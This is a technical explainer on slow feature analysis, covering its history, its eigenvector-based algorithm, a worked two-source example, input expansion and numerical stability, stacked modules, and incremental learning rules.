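# Slow feature analysis and the search for interpretable coordinates in learned representations

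## The slowness principle and what counts as an interpretable coordinate

Slow feature analysis (SFA) finds the quantities in a time-varying signal that change least from one moment to the next. It is unsupervised, so it needs only the signal, without labels for what the signal contains. *Learning Invariance Manifolds* (Wiskott, 1998) introduced the algorithm as a model of how neurons might come to recognise an object whatever its position. Researchers have since used it to separate mixed sounds, to model how rats represent place and, in 2025 and 2026, to read the internal states of language models. Its appeal is that a slow output may correspond to something real that a person can name, such as where an object is or what a text is about.

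Suppose a fixed camera has a view 640 pixels wide, and a striped toy drifts across it at one pixel per frame. If each stripe is five pixels wide, a pixel in the toy's path flips between dark and light every five frames while the toy passes over it. The toy takes about 640 frames to cross the view, and its identity stays the same throughout. The pixel values together contain the toy's position and identity, but no single pixel gives either. In *Temporal slowness as an unsupervised learning principle*, Berkes (2005) describes the same contrast for visual scenes in general. The light at one point changes with every small shift of a textured object or of the observer's head, while the identity and location of objects change much more slowly. Identity and location are factors of variation, which are quantities in the world that can change independently.

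The slowness principle applies this contrast in reverse. It recommends searching for functions of the flickering input whose outputs change slowly, because those outputs are expected to reflect the factors behind the input. The functions have to be instantaneous, so that each output value depends on the current input alone. Without that restriction the task would be trivial, since averaging over the last hundred frames makes almost any signal slow. Escalante-B. and Wiskott (2012), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, point out that such averaging also introduces a delay and loses fast detail. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, argue that the restriction makes a slow output meaningful, because a function with no memory can produce one only if something slow lies behind the input. Their argument requires a limited set of functions,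 because a flexible enough function can fit accidents of a short recording and produce a slow output on that recording alone.

The slowness principle rests on an assumption about the world that can be wrong. As Escalante-B. and Wiskott state it, many of the things an animal needs to know, such as the position and identity of its prey, change much more slowly than its sensory signals, so functions with slow outputs should pick out what matters to the animal. But some important events are brief, such as the snap of a twig, and some very slow changes, such as fading daylight, are often irrelevant. *A Theoretical Basis for Emergent Pattern Discrimination in Neural Systems* (Klampfl and Maass, 2010) describes experiments in which researchers swapped one object for another during a jump of the viewer's eyes, when vision is briefly blind. The viewers came to merge the different objects into a single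 percept. This suggests that human vision uses closeness in time as a cue that two views show the same object, which leads to errors when an experimenter swaps the objects.

### Learning from closeness in time before 2002

The idea is about a decade older than SFA. In the 1989 survey *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Geoffrey Hinton suggested training each unit in the middle layer of a neural network with its state for the previous input as the target. The network would then produce similar codes for inputs that arrive close together in time. Hinton added that the process generating the inputs must have underlying parameters that change more slowly than the inputs themselves, a condition that also applies to all the later work.

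Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, used closeness in time to learn to recognise a pattern wherever it falls on the retina. The learning rule changes each connection weight *w* in proportion to ȳ(*x* − *w*), where *x* is the input on that connection and ȳ is a running average of the unit's recent output. Suppose a vertical line sweeps across the view and a unit responds to it at one location. When the line moves on, ȳ is still high, so the unit's connection to the now-active detector for a vertical line at the next location grows stronger. After many sweeps the unit responds to vertical lines anywhere. Becker, in *Learning to categorize objects using temporal coherence*, observes that this was a fairly easy case because the inputs were already detectors for oriented lines, and successive sweeps had no active inputs in common.

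All such schemes face the difficulty that the slowest possible output is constant. In *Removing Time Variation with the Anti-Hebbian Differential Synapse*, Mitchison (1991) proposed a rule to keep systematic drifts in a unit's inputs out of its output. The rule weakens a connection whenever its input and the unit's output change in the same direction. On its own, it shrinks every weight to zero, so Mitchison held the overall size of the weights fixed and added a term to select one solution among the many with minimal variation. Berkes objects that fixing the size of the weights makes the result depend on the numerical range of each input, and considers it more reasonable to fix the variance of the output.

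*Learning Perceptually Salient Visual Parameters Using Spatiotemporal Smoothness Constraints* (Stone, 1996) addresses the collapse differently, by maximising the variance of a unit's output over long periods while minimising it over short ones. A constant output fails this objective because it has no long-term variance. Stone's "key assumption" is that perceptually salient quantities, such as the depth of a surface, vary smoothly over time. The model learned to recover disparity, the small offset between the two eyes' images that can be used to work out depth, despite occasional sudden jumps in disparity.

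Becker and Hinton also sought to extract depth, in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, but they used closeness in space as the cue. They trained small network modules on adjacent patches of an image pair so that the modules' outputs would agree, assuming that neighbouring patches have common causes in the world. Becker then applied the scheme to time, training a network so that its classification of one input would be informative about its classification of the next. The inputs were shifted versions of six random six-pixel patterns, presented in runs of ten from the same pattern. With the full set of shifts, each output unit responded most strongly to one or two patterns, and some gave mixed responses. With half the shifts, the network separated the six patterns perfectly or nearly so.

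Becker also warns that if the data contain some simpler slow structure, the network will learn that instead of the classes. If the classes differ in average brightness, it can separate them by brightness without using shape. If a pattern's location drifts predictably, it tends to learn a map of locations. The same warning applies to every later use of slowness.

Wiskott's algorithm minimises the same quantity that Mitchison's rule reduces, the mean squared rate of change of the output:

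Δ(*y*) = ⟨ẏ²⟩

Here ẏ is the rate of change of the output *y*, and the angle brackets denote an average over time. For an output with zero mean and unit variance, this number is the Δ-value, and a smaller Δ-value means a slower output. Requiring unit variance rules out constant outputs. Wiskott also allowed nonlinear functions of the input, such as products of two pixel values, and took a series of outputs, called slow features, each uncorrelated with the slower ones before it.

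*Slow feature analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) presented the method in full under its present name. Earlier rules adjusted the weights step by step and could settle on a poor solution, but Wiskott and Sejnowski stress that SFA always finds the best solution within the family of functions it searches. They trained a layered network on patterns moving across a simulated one-dimensional retina with 65 sensors. Several outputs came to depend on which pattern was present and only slightly on its position. Performance fell when a single network had to learn several such invariances at once.

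### Variance, correlation and independence

A representation is a list of numbers, called coordinates, that stands for an input. A camera frame of 640 by 480 grey pixels is a representation with 307,200 coordinates. A list giving only the toy's position and identity would have two. It would also be disentangled, meaning that each coordinate tracks one factor and doesn't change with the others. Researchers have proposed several measures of how disentangled a representation is, which are useful once the true factors are known.

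The variance of a coordinate is its average squared difference from its mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their differences from their means, and it is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), and it lies between −1 and 1. Two coordinates are decorrelated when their correlation is zero.

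The covariance matrix is a table of all the variances and covariances of a representation's coordinates. Its eigenvectors are the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and each eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, one eigenvector points along their sum, with eigenvalue 1.8, and the other points along their difference, with eigenvalue 0.2. These eigenvalues are the variances of the data along the two directions, so most of the variation is shared by both pixels. The sum and the difference are also uncorrelated. SFA rescales the data, computes the covariance matrix of the changes between successive moments, and finds the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

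Decorrelation is weaker than statistical independence, which requires that the distribution of one quantity not depend on the value of the other. Suppose the toy's position *s*, measured from the centre of the view, is equally often −1, 0 and 1. Its square *s*² is then 1, 0 and 1. Because *s* has mean zero, the covariance of *s* and *s*² is the average of *s* × *s*² = *s*³, which is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0. The two are uncorrelated, although *s* completely determines *s*². Covariance measures only linear association, and the fall in *s*² as *s* increases towards the centre cancels the rise beyond it. The same cancellation occurs for any *s* whose distribution is symmetric about zero, provided the averages exist.

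The probabilities show that *s* and *s*² are dependent. If two quantities are independent, the probability of a pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. Here *s* = 1 and *s*² = 0 each have probability 1/3, so independence would require them to occur together with probability 1/9, but they never occur together.

The square *s*² varies faster than *s*, but it can still be slow. Escalante-B. and Wiskott note that squaring a sine wave doubles its frequency. With both signals rescaled to unit variance, this multiplies the Δ-value by four. If the toy swings from side to side once a minute, its squared distance from the centre completes a cycle every thirty seconds, which is still very slow compared with the flicker of the pixels. The requirements of slowness and decorrelation therefore don't exclude *s*² from the slow features, even though it adds no factor that *s* doesn't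 already provide.

### Slow, uncorrelated and interpretable

Slowness, decorrelation and interpretability are different properties of a coordinate, though they are easily confused. A slow coordinate has a low Δ-value on a particular stretch of data, and an uncorrelated one has no linear association with the other coordinates on that data. A coordinate is interpretable, in the sense used here, if it stands for one factor in the world that a person can name. Anyone with the data can check the Δ-values and correlations, but checking the interpretation requires independent knowledge of the factors, which nobody has in the most interesting applications. Since SFA ensures slowness and decorrelation, the central question about it as an interpretive tool is how far coordinates with these two properties are also interpretable.

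SFA's outputs do not always match individual factors, even with only two factors and no nonlinearity. Let *a* and *b* be independent factors, each with mean zero and variance 1. The mixtures (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, but each depends on both factors. The Δ-value of either mixture is the average of the Δ-values of *a* and *b*. If those are 0.01 and 0.04, each mixture has a Δ-value of 0.025, and the slowest output is *a*. If both are 0.01, the mixtures are exactly as slow as the factors, and the slowness criterion does not favor either pair.

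In a 1998 simulation by Wiskott of visual cells receiving input from two eyes, one output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true disparity signal and another had a correlation of 0.97 with stimulus strength. Wiskott notes that this works only if the two quantities vary on clearly separate time scales.

Another of Wiskott's simulations is harder to classify. Five objects moved across a simulated retina, and the top layer of a network produced four slow outputs. The first two together distinguished the objects, though one of the five only weakly, while the other two indicated where an object was. Wiskott labels these pairs "what" and "where", but adds that the division may be an accident of the example. Even if it isn't, the representation is not disentangled, because each object corresponded to its own direction in the plane of the first two outputs. Identity was therefore spread over both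 coordinates, and neither alone could be read as "which object".

Under some conditions, slowness does recover the factor a person has in mind. Klampfl and Maass analysed a sequence of data points from two classes in which the class switches at each step with probability *p*. When *p* is small, nearly all the change from step to step is variation within a class, and the slowest linear output lies along almost the same direction as the one found by Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method for separating classes. Fisher's method needs every point labelled in advance, whereas SFA uses the order of the points instead, as long as neighbours in time usually belong to the same class.

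## How slow feature analysis computes its features

SFA needs a recording of an input *x*(*t*), with several coordinates at each time *t*, and a family of functions to search, such as all weighted sums of those coordinates. It picks functions *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on from the family, and their outputs *y*ⱼ(*t*) = *g*ⱼ(*x*(*t*)) are the slow features. Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014), in *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, state the problem in its usual form. Taking *j* = 1, 2 and so on in turn, choose *g*ⱼ to minimise the Δ-value of *y*ⱼ under three constraints:

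- ⟨*y*ⱼ⟩ = 0 (zero mean)
- ⟨*y*ⱼ²⟩ = 1 (unit variance)
- ⟨*y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ⟩ = 0 for every *i* < *j* (decorrelation)

Real recordings consist of separate samples, so in practice ẏ is the difference *y*(*t* + 1) − *y*(*t*). Seabrook and Wiskott (2024), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, multiply out the square of this difference and obtain

Δ(*y*) = 2(1 − *C*₁)

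where *C*₁ is the correlation between the output and its own value one step later. A feature with a Δ-value of 0.1 therefore has a correlation of 0.95 with its next value. If successive values are unrelated, Δ is 2, and an output that flips between 1 and −1 at every step reaches the maximum of 4.

The unit variance constraint prevents SFA from making an output slower simply by shrinking it towards zero. Berkes and Wiskott note that dividing the mean squared change by the variance has the same effect, because shrinking the signal then leaves the ratio unchanged.

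The zero-mean constraint matters less, and Berkes and Wiskott include it "for convenience only". Without it, the other two conditions as written allow the constant output 1, which has a mean square of 1 and a Δ-value of zero. Seabrook and Wiskott analyse this version and number its outputs from zero. When the family of functions includes constants, output zero is the constant. Every later output must have a zero average product with it, and so must have zero mean, which makes the remaining features the same as those found with the constraint.

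Without the decorrelation constraint, every output would be a copy of the slowest one. The constraint also orders the features. Sprekeler and colleagues point out that it is asymmetric, so the first function is the slowest in the whole family, while the second is the slowest only among those uncorrelated with the first. Computing more features therefore never changes the earlier ones.

The functions take only the current input, so they cannot smooth over time. The order of the samples matters while SFA learns the functions, but Escalante-B. and Wiskott note that afterwards the functions can process single samples independently. Shuffling the frames of a new film would not change the feature values of any frame. It would change a running average, because each average depends on the neighbouring frames.

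### The algorithm

Searching all possible functions is very hard, but restricting the search to weighted sums of a fixed list of functions turns the problem into a standard matrix calculation with five steps.

1. Expand the input, replacing each *x*(*t*) by a fixed list of functions of it, such as its coordinates and all products of two coordinates. Linear SFA skips this step.
2. Centre the result by subtracting each coordinate's average over time.
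3. Whiten it, which means applying a linear transformation that gives the data unit variance in every direction and no correlations. The whitened signal is *z*(*t*).
4. Take the differences *z*(*t* + 1) − *z*(*t*) and compute their covariance matrix.
5. Find the eigenvectors of that matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each one supplies the weights for one slow feature, which is the corresponding weighted sum of the coordinates of *z*.

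To whiten the data, one can project them onto each eigenvector of their covariance matrix and divide each projection by the square root of its eigenvalue. After that, the variance of any weighted sum is the sum of its squared weights, and the covariance of two weighted sums is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights. Weight vectors of length one at right angles to each other therefore satisfy all three constraints, which leaves only their directions to choose.

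The fifth step chooses the weight vectors that give the lowest Δ-values. Any weight vector of length one is a combination of the eigenvectors of the difference covariance matrix, and its Δ-value is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared contribution of each eigenvector. This average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest eigenvalue, so the first slow feature uses the corresponding eigenvector, and its Δ-value equals that eigenvalue. The second weight vector must be at right angles to the first, so the best choice is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, and so on. SFA therefore always finds the best solution in its family of functions. The sign of each feature is arbitrary. If two eigenvalues are equal, as happens when two factors are equally slow, the choice of directions in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors is also arbitrary.

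Whitening and the second search for eigenvectors can also be a single operation. Let *B* be the covariance matrix of the centred, expanded signal and *A* the covariance matrix of its differences. (*A* is strictly a matrix of average products, since the differences need not average exactly zero, but over a long recording this hardly matters.) A feature with weight vector *w* has variance *w*ᵀ*Bw* and mean squared change *w*ᵀ*Aw*, where ᵀ turns the column of weights into a row so that each expression gives one number. At unit variance its Δ-value is the ratio of the two:

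Δ = *w*ᵀ*Aw* / *w*ᵀ*Bw*

The weight vectors that solve the SFA problem are the solutions of

*Aw* = λ*Bw*

with the smallest values of λ. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and an ordinary one is the special case in which *B* is the identity matrix.

Konen (2009) proves in *On the numeric stability of the SFA implementation sfa-tk* that the two procedures agree. Let *S* be the whitening matrix, so that *SBS*ᵀ is the identity. The difference covariance of the whitened data is then *SAS*ᵀ, and each of its eigenvectors *v* satisfies *SAS*ᵀ*v* = λ*v* = λ*SBS*ᵀ*v*. Cancelling *S* on the left gives *A*(*S*ᵀ*v*) = λ*B*(*S*ᵀ*v*), which is the generalised problem with *w* = *S*ᵀ*v*. This step requires *S* to be invertible, which in practice it sometimes isn't. The single-step form saves time and memory because software can compute only the few solutions with the smallest λ, whereas whitening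 requires all the eigenvectors of *B*.

### A worked example with two sources

Suppose a recording contains only mixtures of two factors, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The literature calls such hidden signals sources. Both have zero mean and unit variance, they are uncorrelated, and their changes from step to step are uncorrelated too. The Δ-value of *s*₁ is 0.1 and that of *s*₂ is 0.9. (A sine wave with the first value repeats about every 20 steps, and one with the second about every six.) Two sensors record

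*x*₁ = 2*s*₁ + *s*₂
*x*₂ = *s*₁ + *s*₂

The variance of *x*₁ is 4 + 1 = 5, the variance of *x*₂ is 1 + 1 = 2, and their covariance is 2 + 1 = 3, so the covariance matrix *B* has rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). Replacing the unit variances in these sums with the Δ-values gives the difference covariance *A*. Its entries are 4 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.3, 2 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.1 and 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, so its rows are (1.3, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0). Anyone with the recording can estimate both matrices without knowing the sources.

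The equation *Aw* = λ*Bw* has a solution other than zero only if the determinant of *A* − λ*B* is zero:

(1.3 − 5λ)(1.0 − 2λ) − (1.1 − 3λ)² = λ² − λ + 0.09 = (λ − 0.1)(λ − 0.9) = 0

The two values of λ are the Δ-values of the sources. For λ = 0.1, both rows of *A* − λ*B* are (0.8, 0.8), so the two weights must be equal and opposite. This gives the feature *x*₁ − *x*₂, whose variance is 5 + 2 − 6 = 1, as required. Substituting the sources,

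*x*₁ − *x*₂ = (2*s*₁ + *s*₂) − (*s*₁ + *s*₂) = *s*₁

For λ = 0.9, the rows are (−3.2, −1.6) and (−1.6, −0.8), so the weight on *x*₂ must be −2 times the weight on *x*₁. The second feature is 2*x*₂ − *x*₁ = *s*₂, which also has variance 1.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the most common method for summarising data with many coordinates, instead finds the directions of largest variance. Here the first principal component is 0.85*x*₁ + 0.53*x*₂, which equals 2.23*s*₁ + 1.38*s*₂, a mixture of both sources. It accounts for 98% of the total variance.

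| Signal | In terms of the sources | Δ-value after rescaling to unit variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor *x*₁ | 2*s*₁ + *s*₂ | 0.26 |
| Sensor *x*₂ | *s*₁ + *s*₂ | 0.50 |
| First principal component | 2.23*s*₁ + 1.38*s*₂ | 0.32 |
| Second principal component | 0.20*s*₁ − 0.32*s*₂ | 0.68 |
| First slow feature | *s*₁ | 0.10 |
| Second slow feature | *s*₂ | 0.90 |

PCA ignores the order of the samples, so it cannot use the one property that distinguishes the sources here. Its result also depends on the units. If the first sensor reported millimetres instead of metres, the first principal component would be almost entirely *x*₁, while SFA would adjust its weights and return the same two features.

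Whitening the data also leaves the sources mixed. Dividing each principal component by its standard deviation gives 0.85*s*₁ + 0.53*s*₂ and 0.53*s*₁ − 0.85*s*₂, which are uncorrelated and have unit variance. These signals are related to the sources by only a rotation and a flip of sign, and the covariance matrix of their differences between successive time steps determines which rotation undoes the mixing.

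SFA's clean recovery of the two sources depends on the assumption about their changes. Wiskott (2003), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimal Free Responses*, proved that uncorrelated signals with zero mean and unit variance solve the SFA problem, within the space of their own weighted sums, if the product of any two signals' rates of change also averages zero. The two sources meet that condition by construction. If their changes had a covariance of 0.1 instead, the first slow feature would be about 0.99*s*₁ − 0.12*s*₂, even though the sources were still uncorrelated.

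### Why the input often needs expanding

A weighted sum could undo the mixing above because the sensors had added the sources together. INI's *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a project page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, illustrates a case where no weighted sum works. A point rocks quickly back and forth along a parabola, while the whole parabola moves slowly up and down. The slow vertical motion is the feature to extract. A demonstration script for the programming language R, *demo/sfaDemo.R* (2022), contains the formulas for the point's height *x*₁ and horizontal position *x*₂:

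*x*₁ = sin(*t*) + cos²(11*t*)
*x*₂ = cos(11*t*)

As *t* runs from 0 to 2π, the parabola completes one slow cycle and the point moves back and forth along it 11 times. The height *x*₁ is the slow signal sin(*t*) plus the fast term cos²(11*t*). The fast term is the square of *x*₂, so adding or subtracting a multiple of *x*₂ cannot cancel it. Because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are uncorrelated, and so are their rates of change, Wiskott's theorem implies that linear SFA returns the two inputs, centred and rescaled. Their Δ-values are 97.6 and 121, with rates of change measured per unit of *t*.

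Expanding the input to second degree turns the two coordinates into five: *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₁², *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₂². The slow signal is a weighted sum of these, *x*₁ − *x*₂² = sin(*t*), with weights 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1. Its Δ-value is 1, about a hundredth of the best linear result, and no signal that repeats with this period can be slower. After whitening, the signal's rate of change has little variance in one direction of the five-dimensional space, and the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives that direction. The method therefore finds a function that is linear in the expanded coordinates but nonlinear in the original ones.

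Sometimes a single sample contains too little information for any expansion to help. In *A brief introduction to Slow Feature Analysis* (2017), Hlynsson generates an erratic series by the rule

*s*ₜ = (3.7 + 0.35*d*ₜ) *s*ₜ₋₁ (1 − *s*ₜ₋₁)

where *d* is a slowly changing hidden parameter. One value of *s* says little about *d*, but two neighbouring values determine it, since dividing *s*ₜ by *s*ₜ₋₁(1 − *s*ₜ₋₁) leaves 3.7 + 0.35*d*ₜ. Hlynsson therefore combined four successive values into each input and expanded these to third degree. From a series of 300 points, the slowest feature followed *d* almost exactly. Escalante-B. and Wiskott describe a similar test with another erratic series, in which each input contained ten successive values. The slowest feature had a correlation of 0.96 with the hidden parameter.

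Combining successive input values weakens the restriction against smoothing over time, because a weighted sum of ten successive values can be a ten-step average. The length of the window limits how much this can slow a feature down, so a feature that stays steady for hundreds of steps must still reflect something that changes slowly in the input.

### The cost of expansion

The number of expanded coordinates grows quickly. For *n* inputs and all products up to degree *d*, it is

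(*n* + *d*)! / (*n*! *d*!) − 1

A third-degree expansion turns Hlynsson's four values into 34 coordinates. A hundred inputs become 5,150 coordinates at second degree and 176,850 at third. A 640 by 480 pixel camera frame would have about 47 billion at second degree. According to Escalante-B. and Wiskott, computing time grows as *NI*² + *I*³, where *N* is the number of samples and *I* is the number of coordinates after expansion. At second degree, doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples *I*, which multiplies the first term by about 16 and the second by about 64.

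A common remedy is to reduce the input with PCA before expanding it. In their study of natural images, Berkes and Wiskott cut 512 inputs to 100 and kept 93% of the variance. Without the cut, a second-degree expansion would have had 131,840 coordinates and a covariance matrix with 17 billion entries. But PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and a slow signal may lie partly outside them. In the two-source example, keeping only the first principal component would retain 98% of the variance but make *s*₁ unrecoverable, because that component is a fixed mixture of both sources. Berkes and Wiskott checked for this kind of problem by running a control simulation on smaller image patches without reducing the input.

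Kernel versions of SFA avoid writing out the expanded coordinates. A kernel is a formula that computes the dot product of two expanded inputs (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) directly from the original inputs. For example, for original inputs *u* and *v*, the kernel (1 + *u* · *v*)² corresponds to a second-degree expansion with some rescaling. The calculation then uses a matrix with one row per sample instead of one per expanded coordinate. This helps when there are far fewer samples than expanded coordinates, but a recording of 250,000 frames would need a matrix with over 60 billion entries unless the user selected a subset of the frames.

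A neural network can also learn the expansion. *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* (2018) uses an approximate form of whitening that allows the network to learn nonlinear functions through gradient-based training. Training may stop at a solution that is not the slowest one the network could represent, so this method does not have the guarantee that comes with a fixed list of functions.

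A richer expansion is not always better, even when it is computationally feasible. Escalante-B. and Wiskott call the choice of expansion crucial because one that is too simple cannot express the slow feature, while one that is too complex may fit chance patterns in the training data.

### When the covariance matrix is singular

Expansion can also cause numerical failure. If one expanded coordinate is an exact weighted sum of the others throughout the recording, some direction in the expanded space has zero variance. The covariance matrix *B* is then singular, meaning it has an eigenvalue of zero and no inverse. *B* is always singular when there are fewer samples than expanded coordinates. Whitening would then divide by the square root of zero. In the generalised eigenvalue problem, the ratio that defines Δ becomes 0/0 in the same direction, because a signal that never varies also never changes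 from step to step. The computed result then depends on rounding errors.

Konen found the problem in sfa-tk, a widely available Matlab toolkit that solved the generalised form. The test data were 6,000 points of a series like Hlynsson's, but regular instead of erratic, so successive values nearly determined one another. With four successive values per input, the second-degree expansion had 14 coordinates and the toolkit worked. With eight values, it had 44 coordinates but only 24 independent directions. The supposedly slowest output then had a variance of about 0.0000001 instead of 1. Rescaled to a variance of 1, it changed as fast as a sine wave with about 388 cycles over the recording, compared with about 12 for the true hidden parameter. The toolkit also returned negative and complex eigenvalues, which are impossible for a mean squared change.

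Konen fixed the problem by returning to the two-step procedure and discarding, during whitening, every direction whose variance is less than a ten-millionth of the largest. The corrected program gave an output with unit variance and the right slowness in every case, including one with 495 expanded coordinates and only 35 independent directions. Cut-offs from one millionth to one trillionth gave virtually the same results. Discarding these directions does not usually discard slow features, because a slow feature has a small mean squared change relative to its variance, whereas the discarded directions have almost no variance.

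Adding a little random noise to the input also worked, because noise gives every direction some variance, but the amount needed tuning. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 repaired every case, while a hundredth of that amount left some cases unrepaired. In one of these, 64 of the 65 directions were independent, and the one missing direction ruined the output. Konen expects such failures to be rare in natural, noisy recordings and more common in very regular or very small data sets, and advises users to check the number of independent directions whenever they run SFA.

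### Stacking SFA modules

Researchers usually apply SFA in layers to images and other inputs with thousands of coordinates. Each module in the first layer receives a small block of the input, such as one patch of an image, and outputs the few slowest features it finds. Each module in the next layer does the same with the outputs of several neighbouring modules, and so on, up to a single module that covers the whole image. Escalante-B. and Wiskott describe a four-layer network in which every module passes on 30 features.

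Using small modules greatly reduces the number of coordinates. A face image of 135 by 135 pixels has about 166 million second-degree coordinates, but a module that combines the outputs of four others has only 120 inputs, which expand to 7,380. Small modules also have fewer weights to fit, which reduces the risk of overfitting. The nonlinearity accumulates across layers, so if each layer computes second-degree functions of the layer below, the top of a four-layer network can compute functions of degree 16, although no module expands its input beyond second degree.

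Stacked SFA modules are not guaranteed to find the optimal features, because each module finds the slowest features of its own input, and the next layer may need others. Suppose a signal *n* jumps at random between 1 and −1, one block of the input contains *n*, and another contains the product *ns*, where *s* is slow. Multiplying the two gives *n*²*s* = *s*, so a second-degree function of both blocks would recover *s*. Within its own block, however, each signal looks like fast noise. If the first-layer modules have slower features to pass on, they drop both signals, and no later layer can reconstruct *s*. Escalante-B. and Wiskott report that stacking nevertheless works well in practice, and suggest that this is because low-level features in most real data are confined to small regions. This is plausible for images, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. For inputs whose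 coordinates have no natural neighbourhoods, the user has to decide which ones to group, and a poor grouping can hide a slow signal that SFA on the whole input would have found.

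## How later features are kept uncorrelated with earlier ones

Each slow feature is the slowest signal uncorrelated with the ones before it, and standard SFA computes all of them at once from a single set of eigenvectors. Methods that learn from a stream of data or train a deep network often compute features differently, and several keep them uncorrelated but don't order them by slowness. This matters for interpretation because the unordered outputs can be mixtures of the features that SFA would have found.

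### Why right angles give uncorrelated outputs

For the whitened signal *z*, the covariance of two outputs is the dot product of their weight vectors, *w*ᵢᵀ*w*ⱼ, so vectors at right angles give uncorrelated outputs.

Perpendicular weight vectors correspond to uncorrelated features only after whitening. In the earlier two-source example, the slow features had weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 2) on the raw sensors, and they are uncorrelated even though these vectors are about 162 degrees apart. The weights (1, −1) and (1, 1) are at right angles, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.83.

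SFA uses the eigenvectors of *D*, the covariance matrix of the changes in *z*. This matrix is symmetric, so any two of its eigenvectors satisfy

λⱼ*w*ᵢᵀ*w*ⱼ = *w*ᵢᵀ*Dw*ⱼ = λᵢ*w*ᵢᵀ*w*ⱼ

If the two eigenvalues differ, the outer expressions can be equal only if *w*ᵢᵀ*w*ⱼ is zero. The eigenvectors are therefore at right angles automatically, and one eigendecomposition satisfies every decorrelation constraint. (If the eigenvalues are equal, the software can still choose eigenvectors at right angles.)

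The middle expression is the covariance of the two features' changes, which is also zero. Slow features are therefore uncorrelated both in their values and in their step-to-step changes. Many other sets of outputs have uncorrelated values, but their changes are usually correlated.

### Extracting one feature at a time

An equivalent procedure, known as deflation, follows the definition more literally:

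1. Find the slowest feature, *y*₁ = *w*₁ᵀ*z*.
2. Subtract its contribution from the signal, leaving *z* − *w*₁*y*₁.
3. Find the slowest feature of what remains, and repeat.

After the subtraction, no weighted sum of the remaining signal is correlated with *y*₁. But the subtraction removes only linear association. If *y*₁ is a position *s* with a symmetric distribution, the subtraction leaves *s*² unchanged, and removing it requires a nonlinear method.

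The subtraction causes a problem in step 3 because it leaves a direction in which the signal is always zero and so never changes. If the sources have Δ-values of 0.1 and 0.9, the eigenvalues of *D* become 0 and 0.9, and a search for the smallest eigenvalue returns the direction of the first source again. One solution is to drop that direction and continue with one fewer coordinate. *Incremental Slow Feature Analysis* (Kompella, Luciw and Schmidhuber, 2011) instead adds a large number to the eigenvalue of each direction already found. In this example, adding 1 to the first source's original eigenvalue gives 1.1 and 0.9, so the second source now has the smallest eigenvalue.

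### Why the order matters

Consider an algorithm that keeps two outputs uncorrelated with unit variance and minimises the sum of their Δ-values, without ranking them. Suppose the sources *s*₁ and *s*₂ again have Δ-values of 0.1 and 0.9, with uncorrelated values and uncorrelated changes. Rotating the outputs by an angle θ gives

*y*₁ = cos θ *s*₁ + sin θ *s*₂
*y*₂ = −sin θ *s*₁ + cos θ *s*₂

The weight vectors keep their length and stay at right angles, so the outputs satisfy the constraints at every angle.

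| Rotation | Δ-value of *y*₁ | Δ-value of *y*₂ | Sum | Sum with *y*₁ counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 20° | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

At 45 degrees each output is an equal mixture of both sources, but the sum of the Δ-values is the same as for the pure sources. If the recording also contained a third source with a Δ-value of 1.5, including any of it in either output would raise the sum. Minimising the sum therefore finds the plane spanned by the two slowest sources, but doesn't determine which coordinates to use within that plane.

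Counting the first output twice restores the coordinates. The loss becomes 1.1 + 0.8 sin² θ, which is lowest when *y*₁ is *s*₁, up to sign. The factor 0.8 is the difference between the two weights (2 − 1) times the difference between the two Δ-values (0.9 − 0.1). SFA needs no such weights because it makes the first feature as slow as possible before it chooses the second.

The order of the features matters when someone wants to interpret a single coordinate, but some applications don't need it. Rotating the outputs leaves the distance between any two inputs' representations unchanged, and a linear model that uses all the outputs predicts equally well after a rotation.

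Recovering *s*₁ and *s*₂ from rotated outputs takes fairly little computation. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance matrix of the outputs' changes has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.1 and 0.9, and projecting the outputs onto its eigenvectors gives back *s*₁ and *s*₂. This amounts to running linear SFA on the outputs. With ten outputs, the matrix is only 10 by 10, however large the network is.

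### Learning from a stream of data

Standard SFA needs the whole recording before it can compute its covariance matrices. Kompella and colleagues replace both eigenvector calculations with updates that use one sample at a time. The first update finds the directions for whitening:

*v* ← (1 − η)*v* + η(*u* · *v*/‖*v*‖)*u*

Here *u* is the centred input, *v* is the current estimate of a direction and η is a small learning rate. The rule is Hebbian, meaning it strengthens a connection when its input and the unit's output are active together. The length of *v* approaches the eigenvalue, which is also needed for whitening. To find later directions, the method subtracts the contributions of the earlier ones from *u*.

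The second update finds the slow features, with ż as the change in the whitened input:

*w* ← 1.5*w* − ηż(ż · *w*) − η‖*w*‖²*w*

The middle term is anti-Hebbian. It weakens a connection when its input and the output change in the same direction, much as Mitchison's 1991 rule did. The other two terms stop the weights from shrinking to zero.

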